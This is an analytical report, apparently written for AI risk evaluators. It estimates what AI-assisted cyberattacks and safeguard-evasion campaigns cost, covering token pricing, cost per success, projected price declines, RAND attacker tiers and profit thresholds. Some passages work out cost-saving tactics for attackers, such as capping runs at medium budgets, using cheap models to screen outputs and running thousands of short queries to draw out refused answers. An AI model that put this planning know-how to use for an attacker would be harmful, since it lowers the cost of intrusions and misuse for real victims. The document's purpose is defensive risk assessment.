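Output costs 60% more on Claude Fable 5.2 than it did on Opus 4.6, yet the run costs slightly less because cache reads are so much cheaper. GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.1 have the same input and output prices, but the run costs 74% more on GPT-6 Astra. A comparison of headline prices would miss both differences.

The table assumes that every model would use the same number of tokens in the same mix, which is unlikely. The bill will be different for a model that writes longer reasoning or takes more steps.

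Some price lists also contain surcharges and discounts that can matter more than the choice of model:

- OpenAI charges double for input and cache use, and one and a half times as much for output, on any GPT-6 Astra request with more than 272,000 input tokens. If every request in the illustrative run were that long, it would cost $319 instead of $172. Anthropic has no such surcharge on its recent models.
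- Both companies halve the price for batch processing, where the customer accepts a delay. This suits thousands of independent queries much better than an agent run, in which each step has to wait for the last. OpenAI also takes 30% off background requests on GPT-6.2 Astra that may take up to two hours. An agent that made 200 such requests one after another could need more than two weeks.
- Anthropic's fast mode doubles the price of Fable 5.2, so an attacker in a hurry would pay about $159 for the illustrative run.

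Prices can also rise. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was due to double from $2 and $10 to $4 and $20 on 1 December 2026, when an introductory offer ended. Every estimate should state the date of the price list it uses.

Some capabilities are restricted even when their list price is low. Anthropic sends many Fable 5.2 queries about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models when its safeguards flag them. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model at the same price, with fewer of those safeguards. TecAdmin reports that Anthropic sells it only to verified organisations and, through a security product, to enterprise customers. OpenAI's restricted model for security work, GPT-6 Cyber, costs $20 for input and $100 for output, and the illustrative run would cost $344 on it.

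### Cost per success

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting cost per success, which includes the cost of failed runs, alongside the success rate. It gives two examples from Irregular's own cybersecurity challenges:

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per run | Average cost of a successful run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a cryptographic scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
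| Movement through a network using a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Although the success rate is only 1.7%, almost anyone could afford the $224. The second challenge has the higher success rate but costs four times as much per success.

The cost of an attack has to include failed runs. In the column for successful runs, a run on the second challenge cost $7.15, less than a hundredth of the cost per success with failures included. Successful runs are cheaper because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while failed runs continue to the limit. Reporting only the cost of the successful run in a demonstration can therefore understate the bill by a factor of 100 or more.

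Small samples make these figures uncertain. One success in 24 runs would give a rate of 4.16%. If that was the count, the true cost per success could be anywhere from about $190 to $38,000.

The cost per success on The Last Ones has to be estimated from separate sources, because Crosley had found no published price for a completed run as of early October 2026, and neither of the Opus models that AISI priced had finished the simulation. The best measured success rate for Mythos Preview is 6 in 10. At the estimated $430 per run, a success would cost about $720, though the range is about $490 to $1,640 because ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the true rate. If a model with Fable 5.2's prices succeeded equally often and used the same number of tokens, a success would cost about $130. At the same prices but with GPT-5.5's success rate of 3 in 10, it would cost about $265. These figures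 assume every run uses the full 100 million tokens, so they are slightly too high if successful runs end early.

Cost per success is an average, so an unlucky attacker may spend more. At $85 per run and a success rate of 0.3%, the average is about $28,000, but an attacker who wants a 95% chance of success needs to budget $85,000, or three times as much.

An attacker can spend less by using a model with a higher price per token. Anthropic tested whether its models could turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits, with 250 trials per model. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 trials and Opus 4.6 in two. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token but succeeded about 90 times as often. If the two models used similar numbers of tokens, each success with Mythos Preview cost about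 one-eighteenth as much. The test removed some of Firefox's protections, including its sandbox, and nobody outside Anthropic has replicated it, so the ratio may not hold for a fully protected browser.

When a model never succeeds, the total spent still gives a lower bound on the cost per success. Irregular asks evaluators to report the total, because a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. By the rule from the previous section, N failures put the success rate below about 3/N with 95% confidence, so the cost per success is more than about a third of what the evaluator has spent. After $10,000 without a success, it is above about $3,300. After $2, it is above about 67 cents, which rules out almost nothing. The rule assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble the attacker's own.

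### Why the cheapest token budget is in the middle

A made-up task shows why AISI and Irregular found the lowest cost per success at a medium token budget. Out of 100 runs, 2 succeed after $1 of spending, 18 after $5, 10 after $10 and 5 after $50. The other 65 would never succeed. Each run stops when it succeeds or reaches the spending cap.

| Cap per run | Successes | Cost of all 100 runs | Cost per success |
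|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2 | $100 | $50 |
| $5 | 20 | $492 | $25 |
| $10 | 30 | $892 | $30 |
| $50 | 35 | $3,692 | $105 |

At a cap of $1, nearly every run ends before it can succeed, so the attacker pays for 98 failures. A $5 cap produces ten times as many successes for about five times the money. Raising the cap from $10 to $50 adds five successes for $2,800, or $560 each, because the attacker also pays for 65 runs that reach the new limit without succeeding. Starting new runs at the $5 cap would produce five successes for about $125.

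The same arithmetic applies to Irregular's second challenge, where failures cost far more than successes. If every successful run finished within $10, capping all runs at $10 would cut the cost per success from $965 to $240 or less. An evaluator can check this by using existing logs to find when each success happened and recalculating the bill at lower caps.

The calculation applies to repeated runs at one task. If short runs never succeed against an attacker's only target, the attacker still has to pay for the higher cap.

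### The price of 10,000 short queries

An attacker trying to get an answer that a model normally refuses has a very different bill. Suppose each query has 500 tokens of fresh input and gets a 1,000-token reply, including reasoning. The table shows the cost of 10,000 such queries at November 2026 prices. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra share a column because they charge the same for fresh input and output. GPT-6.2 Sol is OpenAI's cheaper model.

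| Case | GPT-6.2 Sol | Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Standard price | $110 | $440 |
| Batch processing at half price | $55 | $220 |
| Standard price with 10,000 more reasoning tokens per reply | $1,110 | $4,440 |

On Fable 5.2, the campaign of short queries uses 15 million tokens and costs $440, while the illustrative agent run uses 100 million and costs $79. The blended price per million tokens is about $29 for the campaign and $0.79 for the run. The campaign's price is higher because most of its tokens are output and it has no long history to reread at a discount. Applying the agent run's blended price to the short queries would underestimate their cost by a factor of 37.

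Reasoning tokens are the largest uncertainty because they can raise the bill tenfold. Refusals are often short, which lowers the average cost per query, so the average has to come from a sample with roughly the same mix of refusals and answers the attacker would see.

If 0.3% of the queries succeed, the campaign yields about 30 successes at roughly $15 each on the more expensive models. Because each query is cheap, the attacker can afford a low success rate as long as the provider keeps allowing more queries.

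### What measured runs and searches have cost

AISI has published real costs for its shorter cybersecurity tasks. Each run was limited to 50 million tokens, and the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. At the blended price of the Opus runs, 50 million tokens would cost about $43, so the average run probably ended well before its limit. Irregular allowed 1,000 steps per run. Its easier challenges averaged less than $1 per run, medium and most hard challenges up to $20, and a few of the hardest nearly $100.

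AISI compared Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 with open-weight models, which were cheaper in both comparisons. On tasks that both models in a comparison solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and $12.50 for Opus 4.5, though the two sets of tasks differed. These figures include no failures, so they are close to the true cost per success. They may cover all five attempts that AISI made at each task, in which case one success cost about $3.

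In another AISI result, which Crosley describes, GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds and $1.73 to solve a challenge in analysing compiled software that had taken an expert roughly 12 hours. The $1.73 is the cost of one successful run and doesn't measure how often such runs fail.

Developers' own reports on searches for software flaws are more useful when they count the whole search. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers describe about 1,000 runs on the operating system OpenBSD. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total, or at most about $20 each on average, and turned up one critical flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the critical flaw cost less than $50, but the researchers point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

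That search cost just under $20,000 per success if only the critical flaw counts, or around $500 if all of the roughly 40 findings count. The first figure is closer to the cost for an attacker who needs one flaw serious enough to use, and the second is closer to the cost for a defender who wants to fix everything. Both figures come from a single search, so another $20,000 might find two critical flaws or none.

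Other reports give costs for the step after discovery. Help Net Security writes that Anthropic turned a known memory error in the Linux kernel into an exploit that gave full control of a machine, in under a day and for less than $2,000 in inference. According to Crosley, a frontier model found a five-step route of attack for less than £150 in tokens when AISI tested it on a copy of its own research platform, and the whole project cost less than £1,000.

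These reports cover successful projects, and organisations have less reason to publish the cost of a search that found nothing. Irregular adds that the documents developers publish with new models usually give success rates but little or no information on cost, except those for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Until more developers report costs, an evaluator will usually have to measure them on the tasks in question.

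### Costs outside the token bill

Infrastructure for a closed model is cheap because the provider supplies the hardware. OpenAI charges $0.12 per 20 minutes for a small virtual machine in which an agent can run programs, so a ten-hour run adds $3.60, and 1,000 such runs add $3,600, or about 4% of the $85,000 token bill. Web searches cost $10 per 1,000 at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Practice targets, rented servers and accounts lost to bans can add more.

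Labour is harder to price. Somebody has to set up the software around the model, choose targets and restart runs that stall. Irregular expects a sophisticated group that invests in its own tools to pay less per attempt than an evaluator does, and an unskilled attacker who cannot reproduce the evaluator's setup to pay more. It recommends adding a safety margin to the estimate to allow for attackers with better methods. The first run may take weeks of preparation and the next 999 very little, while every run uses tokens, so labour is a larger share of the bill in small campaigns.

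The largest omission is usually the cost of sorting true successes from false ones. AISI's search of its own platform cost little in tokens, but according to Crosley, its most experienced engineers had to judge which of the reports from its code review mattered. Months of searching with Mythos have produced more reported bugs than people can examine, and most have never been checked by a human, according to a Help Net Security headline.

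Suppose an attacker pays for 1,000 runs at $20 each, and 30 of them find a usable flaw. An automatic check passes all 30 and 10% of the failures, which leaves 127 reports for an expert to review. If each report takes four hours at $100 an hour, the review costs $50,800, two and a half times the $20,000 token bill, and the cost per success rises from $667 to $2,360. If the check passed only 1% of the failures, the review would cost about $16,000 and each success about $1,200. That improvement would save the attacker about $35,000, compared with $20,000 if the tokens were free.

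The imbalance is greater for short queries. If a person spent two minutes on each of the 10,000 answers at $50 an hour, checking them would take 333 hours and cost almost $17,000, compared with $440 for the answers. A second model could read them all for about $40 at GPT-6.2 Sol's prices and send only the promising ones to a person. That works for an attacker who wants to know whether the target model answered or refused. Checking whether an answer is correct may still require an expert or a physical test, and neither becomes cheaper when token prices fall.

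## Projecting the bill as prices fall

The campaign of 1,000 runs that costs $85,000 at today's prices will probably cost less in a year. Published estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper range from 7% to a factor of 900 a year, largely because researchers measured different things.

### List price, capability price and frontier cost

The list price is what a provider charges per token for one named model. The capability price is the least it costs to reach a fixed level of performance with any model available at the time. The frontier cost is what a run costs on the best model available.

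Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices and found that an index tracking each model's own price fell only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Such an index misses most of buyers' gains, which come when a provider releases a better model at about the price of an older one.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Over the same period, the cost of running the benchmark on the best-scoring model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both can happen because better scores take more computing. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly higher score needs a hundred times as much of it, achieving the new record costs ten times as much as the old one did.

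The capability price applies to an attacker who needs a fixed capability, such as the ability to complete one particular intrusion. METR (2026) defines a matching measure, "expenditure at fixed score", as the lowest spending at which a model reaches a chosen score. The frontier cost applies to an attacker who always needs the best model, perhaps because the target's defences keep improving. If the frontier cost followed the trend that Gundlach and colleagues found, 1,000 runs that cost $85,000 would cost between $255,000 and $1.5 million a year later.

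### How researchers measured the fall in capability prices

In a 2025 study, Epoch AI combined token prices with scores on six benchmarks. For each level of performance, such as GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, it fitted a trend to the prices of models that had set a new lowest price for that level. The price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year depending on the level, with a median of 50. Using only data since January 2024 raised the median to 200. Epoch AI left out reasoning models because they use so many more tokens that their price per token is misleading. It also warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

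Gundlach and colleagues multiplied prices by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, so their results include the cost of reasoning. They covered April 2024 to November 2025 and focused on models that scored higher or cost less than earlier ones. The cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on science questions, 11.7 on competition mathematics and 4.7 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. The repair tasks are the most similar of the three to an attacker's agent runs, but that estimate rests on 13 data points, and its 90% confidence interval runs from a 47% annual rise to a 32-fold annual fall.

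Emberson and Roodman used a similar approach in *The Plunging Price of Thought*, a September 2026 report for Epoch AI. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, they tracked the lowest cost of reaching each score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, counting all the tokens used. That cost fell 47% a quarter, or by a factor of about 13 a year. OpenAI's o3 model reached one score on the science questions for $0.30 per question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004.

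Zhu found that the average token price across the whole market, adjusted for the models' capability, fell about 40% a year (95% confidence interval 10% to 59%), a factor of only 1.7. It did not fall between January and July 2026.

Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task but could not establish whether it had risen or fallen. Two of the three main series rose and one fell, and every interval included zero. The November 2026 version therefore withdraws a per-task result from an earlier version. The main weakness is that the token counts come from a single measurement in summer 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's study, so they cannot confirm or contradict the 13-fold decline reported there.

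### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the gap comes from comparing the cheapest suitable model with the average one, since an attacker can ignore the overpriced models that Zhu's main index includes. But Zhu found that even the lowest token price among models above a fixed level of capability fell by a factor of only 1.6 or 2.3 a year, depending on the level. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore’s Law*, also found slow declines within market tiers, with token prices halving every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones (annual factors of about 1.9 and 1.6).

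Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Epoch AI's 2025 figures are higher partly because they include the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. This fits poorly with Epoch AI's finding that prices fell even faster after January 2024. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that counting tokens lowers the estimate, which is more plausible but probably explains only part of the difference. When Epoch AI compared the two methods on six trends, the largest gap was between a 200-fold yearly fall in the cost of an evaluation and a 400-fold yearly fall in the price per token.

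A third suggested explanation is that Gundlach and colleagues had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark as Epoch AI. Epoch AI accepted trends based on as few as four prices, and a line fitted to so few points over a short period can easily give an extreme annual rate.

How fast costs fall also depends on the level of performance and how recently a model first reached it. In the data that Gundlach and colleagues used, the cost of the highest range of science scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, and that of the lowest range by a factor of only 1.7. Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of reaching a score fell 66% a quarter when a model first reached it and 32% a quarter two years later, which correspond to factors of about 75 and 5 a year. One possible reason is that a new capability sells for a high price until competitors catch up, an explanation that Hindustan Times' *AI gets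 cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* attributes to the report.

All of these estimates may be too high for an attacker's purposes, because developers can train models on benchmark questions or similar material. A cheap model then matches an expensive one on the test but not on other work. Zhu found signs of this in six benchmarks, and excluding those benchmarks reduced the estimated price fall from 59% to 32% a year under one method. The ranking of the models barely changed, so a correct ranking doesn't prove that the price trend is right.

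For an attacker who needs a fixed capability, the most reasonable central assumption is that costs fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. This range accounts for token use as well as prices and is based on the models a cost-conscious buyer would choose. Emberson and Roodman's estimate, a factor of 13, is not far above it. A factor of 50 works as a fast case for a capability that has just appeared. Nobody has measured the trend on attack tasks.

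### The projection formula

If the capability price falls by a constant factor r each year, the bill after t years is:

C(t) = C₀ / r^t

C₀ is the bill today. To find when an actor with budget B can afford the campaign, set C(t) equal to B and solve for t:

t = ln(C₀ / B) / ln(r)

An actor with $1,000 can afford the $85,000 campaign once its cost falls to 1/85 of that amount. If prices fall tenfold each year (r = 10), that takes ln(85) / ln(10), or about 1.9 years.

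| Annual factor r | Bill after one year | Bill after two years | Wait until the bill is $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $17,000 | $3,400 | 2.8 years |
| 10 | $8,500 | $850 | 1.9 years |
| 50 | $1,700 | $34 | 1.1 years |

The waiting time depends on the logarithm of today's bill, so moderate errors in that bill have a limited effect. If the true figure were $170,000, the wait at r = 10 would be less than four months longer. Larger errors still matter. At the same rate of decline, it would take more than two years for the price to fall from $12,500 to $85, the two prices discussed earlier for a run of 100 million tokens.

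Treating r as constant is a simplification. Suppose the quarterly fall slows steadily from 66% to 32% over two years, as Emberson and Roodman's averages suggest. A capability that is new today would become roughly 30 to 40 times cheaper in the first year but only 8 or 9 times cheaper in the second. The $85,000 bill would fall to about $2,500 after one year and $300 after two, and the actor with $1,000 would wait about 16 months. If the capability were already two years old and its price fell by a steady 32% a quarter, the actor would wait almost three years. An evaluator should therefore choose r according to how long models have had the capability.

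Prices also fall in steps. In Zhu's index, February and September 2025 accounted for half of the decline over 18 months, because cheap and capable new models entered the data then. An attacker may see no change for half a year and then a large drop within a week, so the formula gives an approximate date at best.

### What happened to prices in autumn 2026

The table compares list prices per million tokens that *GameLogicBench* (2026) checked on 15 August with those that *SynthDCB* (2026) collected on 28 October. The last column shows what the previous section's illustrative run of 100 million tokens would cost at these prices, assuming that OpenAI charges its usual 25% extra for cache writes and that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, charges nothing extra.

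| Model | Date | Input | Cache read | Output | Illustrative run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August | $5.00 | $0.50 | $30.00 | $91 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | October | $4.00 | $0.40 | $20.00 | $69 |
| GPT-6 Sol | October | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $34 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | August | $0.14 | $0.0028 | $0.28 | $0.83 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October | $0.30 | $0.006 | $1.20 | $2.38 |

OpenAI cut the price of an existing model, which is unusual, and priced its successor, GPT-6 Sol, at half the reduced rate. DeepSeek's newer model costs nearly three times as much to run as its older one. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, cost $3 for input and $15 for output in both August and October.

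The table also shows how much the bill depends on the capability the attacker needs. If DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded as often as the Opus models behind the $85 figure and used the same number of tokens, 1,000 runs would cost about $2,400 at current prices.

The illustrative run cost $86 on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $49 on Opus 5.5, a 1.75-fold fall. For the cost per success to fall fivefold or tenfold, the newer model would also have to succeed more often or use fewer tokens, and it may do both. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 matches the company's Fable 5.1 on much of the work, at a lower price than Opus 5.

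Prices for command-line work, which resembles what an intruder's agent does, also suggest a rapid fall at the high end. *TideSand* (2026) lists a score of 83.2 on Terminal-Bench for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026 at an average price of $11.25 per million tokens. Kimi K3, released 12 weeks later, scored 85.0 at $6.00. If that rate of decline continued for a year, the price would fall 15-fold. But the comparison involves only two models, different organisations tested them, and the average price ignores caching and the number of tokens used.

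### Scarce chips and longer runs

Gundlach and colleagues divided the fall in capability prices into three parts. Hardware became about 30% cheaper a year, improvements in models and software cut costs about threefold a year, and stronger competition probably accounted for the rest. A shortage of computing power could cancel the gains from hardware and competition. If only the threefold improvement remained, the $85,000 campaign would cost about $28,000 after a year, and the actor with $1,000 would have to wait about four years to afford it. The wait would be longer if chips became more expensive.

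Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent publications, reports that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026 and that the capacity available for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year. Prices can stay high if demand grows faster than capacity. An evaluator can watch hourly rental prices for AI chips, which would probably rise early in a shortage. But competition pushes prices down, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* describes a six-week period in which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze theirs.

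Newer models may also use more tokens. In *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a test in which agents search scanned financial records, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had the same list prices for input, cache reads and output, but an attempt cost $2.45 on Argon and $0.62 on GPT-6.1 Sol. Most of the difference came from uncached input, which was about 910,000 tokens per attempt on Argon and about 4,000 on GPT-6.1 Sol.

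The number of tokens needed for a given task can also fall. Epoch AI found that reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. Each GPT-5.2 token was more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold, a pace of about fivefold a year.

An evaluator who uses a trend in token prices therefore has to adjust it for token use. If each year the price per token falls tenfold and the number of tokens needed for the task triples, r is 3.3 instead of 10, and the wait for the actor with $1,000 rises from 1.9 to 3.7 years. The estimates from Gundlach and colleagues and from Emberson and Roodman already include token use, so adjusting them would count it twice.

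Forecasts of companies' total spending on agents don't measure r. Clubic's *L'IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the inference cost of an agent-based business process could rise more than fivefold by 2028. Companies may spend more because they give agents longer and harder work, even as the cost of any fixed task falls.

### When a lower price does not help the attacker

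The formula applies only to the token bill. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs at $20 each, expert review of the results cost $50,800. A tenfold fall in token prices would reduce the total from $70,800 to $52,800, or by about a quarter. With other costs of F, which stay the same, the projection becomes:

C(t) = C₀ / r^t + F

The actor with $1,000 cannot afford the campaign while F exceeds $1,000, however cheap tokens become. F may also fall if cheaper models can take over the checking, but that needs separate evidence.

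Waiting can also reduce what an attack is worth. Suppose an intrusion would earn $50,000 today but cost $85,000, and the cost falls tenfold a year. If owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every six months, the expected earnings fall fourfold a year, and the attack becomes profitable after about seven months. If they patch half every three months, the earnings fall 16-fold a year and the attack never becomes profitable. Defenders can also use cheaper models to find and fix flaws, which may speed up patching.

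Patching gives less protection where owners rarely update their systems, and none where the attacker wants harmful information. Instructions for making a dangerous substance will be as useful in two years as they are now, so the attacker loses little by waiting for prices to fall.

The price studies are also of little use for estimating the costs of attackers who need to get past a model's safeguards, because they measure whether a model can do a task, not whether its safeguards will allow it. If a newer model costs a tenth as much per query but its safeguards let through one harmful request in 3,000 instead of one in 300, the cost per success stays the same. The older model may remain easier to get past, but its list price may not fall, and its provider can withdraw it. Evaluators therefore have to measure the success rate of these attacks on each new model rather than rely on the trend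 in benchmark costs.

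## Matching the bill to actors' budgets and motives

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, describes five budget tiers for attackers. The actor with $1,000, who would have to wait almost two years to afford an $85,000 campaign, matches the lowest tier. The tiers roughly show who can pay a given bill today. Whether they would pay depends on what they want, and some attackers pay nothing because they use stolen accounts.

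### RAND's five tiers

RAND calls the tiers "operational capacity" levels, OC1 to OC5. The table follows the definitions as reproduced in a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

| Tier | People | Time | Budget for one operation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional experience | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
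| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 leading specialists | Years | Up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

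RAND drew up these tiers for the theft of model weights, which requires breaking into an AI developer's systems. The budgets can serve as a starting point for other attacks, but those attacks may need different skills and infrastructure. For example, a team that is good at breaking into networks may be unable to run a biology laboratory. RAND based the tiers on consultation with experts, not on records of attackers' spending, and describes them as thresholds on a continuum.

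The budget tiers are too far apart to show, on their own, whether a small criminal gang could pay for an $85,000 campaign. That campaign costs more than eight times the OC2 budget but less than a tenth of the OC3 budget.

The definitions refer to a total budget. If that includes wages, an OC4 team of 100 people has $100,000 per person for a year's work, and little may be left for tokens. An evaluator who assumes the whole budget is spent on inference will therefore overestimate what most attackers can buy, but this is a reasonable error in a safety assessment.

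### Who can pay for which campaign

The next table compares five kinds of actor with campaigns at four prices. RAND puts industrial espionage organisations in OC3 but has no separate tier for a well-funded company, so the $10 million used here for one is an assumption. Many large companies could afford more but would have trouble hiding the spending in their accounts.

| Actor | Assumed budget | $100 | $10,000 | $1 million | $100 million |
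|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | $1,000 (OC1) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Skilled individual | $10,000 (OC2) | Yes | With the whole budget | No | No |
| Criminal group | $1 million (OC3) | Yes | Yes | With the whole budget | No |
| Well-funded company | $10 million (assumed) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| State service | $10 million (OC4) or $1 billion (OC5) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only as a top priority |

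At the $79 estimated earlier for a run of 100 million tokens on Claude Fable 5.2, $100 pays for one run, $10,000 for 126, $1 million for about 12,700 and $100 million for about 1.3 million. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, an attacker needs a success rate of 2.3% per run with 126 independent runs, 0.024% with 12,700 and 0.00024% with 1.3 million. But a model that fails as often as that last rate implies may be unable to do the task at all, in which case the attacker would gain nothing by spending $100 million instead of $1 million. Spending $100 million makes more sense for an attacker with thousands of targets than for one with a single target.

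The table treats each actor separately, which understates the risk from people with small budgets. An amateur with $1,000 can pay for 12 runs. At a success rate of 0.3% per run, that gives a 3.5% chance of success. If 100 amateurs did the same, they would make 1,200 runs, and the chance that at least one amateur succeeded would be 97%. RAND makes the same point about its own feasibility scores, which describe a single operation. An evaluator therefore needs to estimate how many people would try, as well as how much each could spend.

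A $100 million campaign would take a much larger share of some states' cyber budgets than of others'. RAND reports that the US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, of which the campaign would take less than 3%. It also reports that North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year, of which the campaign would take between an eighth and a quarter. By RAND's definitions, the leading cyber nations can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

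RAND also warns against judging states by the full cost of an attack. In RAND's example, developing a way to break into the Chrome browser might cost $500,000, but a service that already has one can reuse it for much less. The same applies to inference. A state that has already built software for running agents, or owns suitable computers, pays less for each further campaign than you would estimate from list prices.

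### What criminals earn and what exploits sell for

Ransomware groups lock or steal a victim's data and demand money. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, put their total revenue at $820 million in 2025, down from $892 million in 2024, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. Chainalysis expects it may eventually raise the 2025 figure above $900 million, as it raised its first estimate for 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports from the same research that the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,556.

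Infosecurity Magazine adds that there may be as many as 85 smaller, independent groups. If they shared the $820 million equally, each would take in just under $10 million a year, and a $1 million campaign would cost more than a tenth of a group's annual revenue. The money is probably split much less evenly, in which case a few groups could easily afford such a campaign and many could not afford it at all.

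Court cases occasionally reveal the price of an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to attack a system. The US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026) describes a man who stole eight exploit components from his employer and sold them to a Russian broker for up to $4 million, an average of at most $500,000 each. He admitted that the theft cost his employer $35 million, or about $4.4 million per component, so stolen components may sell for far less than they are worth to their owner. SecurityWeek reports that the broker he apparently dealt with offers tens of millions of dollars for Android and iPhone exploits.

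These prices are far above the inference costs in the earlier examples, such as under $20,000 for the search that found a critical flaw in OpenBSD. But turning a flaw into an exploit takes more work, and an exploit for a little-used system may have no buyer. Prices may also fall if AI models make exploits easier to produce.

### The profit test

An attacker who pays for inference and wants to make money should continue as long as

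added chance of success × value of success > added cost

Money already spent doesn't affect whether another attempt is worthwhile, because the attacker can't get it back. The cost of another attempt includes labour, checking and the risk of arrest as well as tokens. If every attempt has the same chance of success, each one is worthwhile whenever the cost per success is below the value of a success. In practice, the chance usually falls after each failure.

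Suppose an attacker searches for a way into a system and pays for the search in five steps of $10,000 each. The second column of the table gives a made-up chance that each step succeeds if all earlier ones have failed. The other columns multiply that chance by the value of getting in, which is $60,000 for one target, about the median ransom payment, and $500,000 for the other.

| Step | Chance of success | Expected gain, $60,000 target | Expected gain, $500,000 target |
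|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $12,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | 12% | $7,200 | $60,000 |
| 3 | 8% | $4,800 | $40,000 |
| 4 | 4% | $2,400 | $20,000 |
| 5 | 1% | $600 | $5,000 |

Only the first step is worth its $10,000 cost against the $60,000 target, while the first four are worth it against the $500,000 target. If the attacker had to commit the full $50,000 in advance, the search would have a 38% chance of success. It would lose about $27,000 on average against the smaller target and make about $142,000 against the larger. A search can therefore be profitable overall and still go on too long, as this one would against the larger target, where the fifth step costs more than it is worth.

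The median payment can overstate the value of a successful attack because it covers only victims who paid, and Computing reports that the share who pay has fallen. If one victim in three paid, the $60,000 target would be worth $20,000 on average, and even the first step would lose money. But an attacker can use the same flaw against every organisation that runs the same software. If it worked on ten victims who each paid $60,000, the search would be worth continuing through the fourth step.

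Falling prices make less valuable targets worth attacking. If each step cost $1,000 instead of $10,000, the first four steps would be profitable against the $60,000 target. But some attackers may still be unable to afford a profitable attack. An amateur with $1,000 would need a partner or a lender to pay for a $10,000 step, even one with an expected gain of $100,000.

### Attackers who do not need a profit

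The profit test doesn't apply to a terrorist group, because the group isn't trying to earn its money back. It may spend everything it has, including on the fifth step with its 1% chance. An evaluator should estimate the chance of success the group's whole budget would buy. The same applies to a lone attacker with a grievance, who may have only small savings but can spend all of them.

Most state services work towards political or military ends, so their governments decide what a success is worth. But some states seek money. *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (Garcia, 2025) reports Chainalysis's estimate that North Korean hackers stole $2 billion in 2025, about 59% of all the cryptocurrency stolen that year. The profit test applies to such thefts but rules out very little, because a $100 million campaign would pay for itself if it increased a haul of that size by more than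 5%.

An evaluator can therefore use the profit test to rule out expensive attacks by fraudsters and ransomware groups, but not attacks meant to kill people or to spy.

### When money is not the constraint

Sometimes an attacker can afford far more attempts than anyone can use. Suppose N is the number of attempts the attacker can pay for and M is the number that the rest of the project can handle. The chance of success is then

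1 − (1 − p)^min(N, M)

If a team can test only ten answers, and each has a 2% chance of working, its chance of success is 18%, whether it generates ten answers or 10,000. More inference helps only if it makes each answer more likely to work. Otherwise the team has to raise M, the number of answers it can test. It could do this by hiring people, but that takes longer than buying tokens and creates more witnesses.

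The verifier often sets M, as in the earlier example where expert review cost more than the runs. Skill can also set M, though it seems to matter less than it did. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It gave each account a risk score that reflected the user's intent, the model's contribution and the possible harm. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28). The share of accounts with medium or higher risk rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

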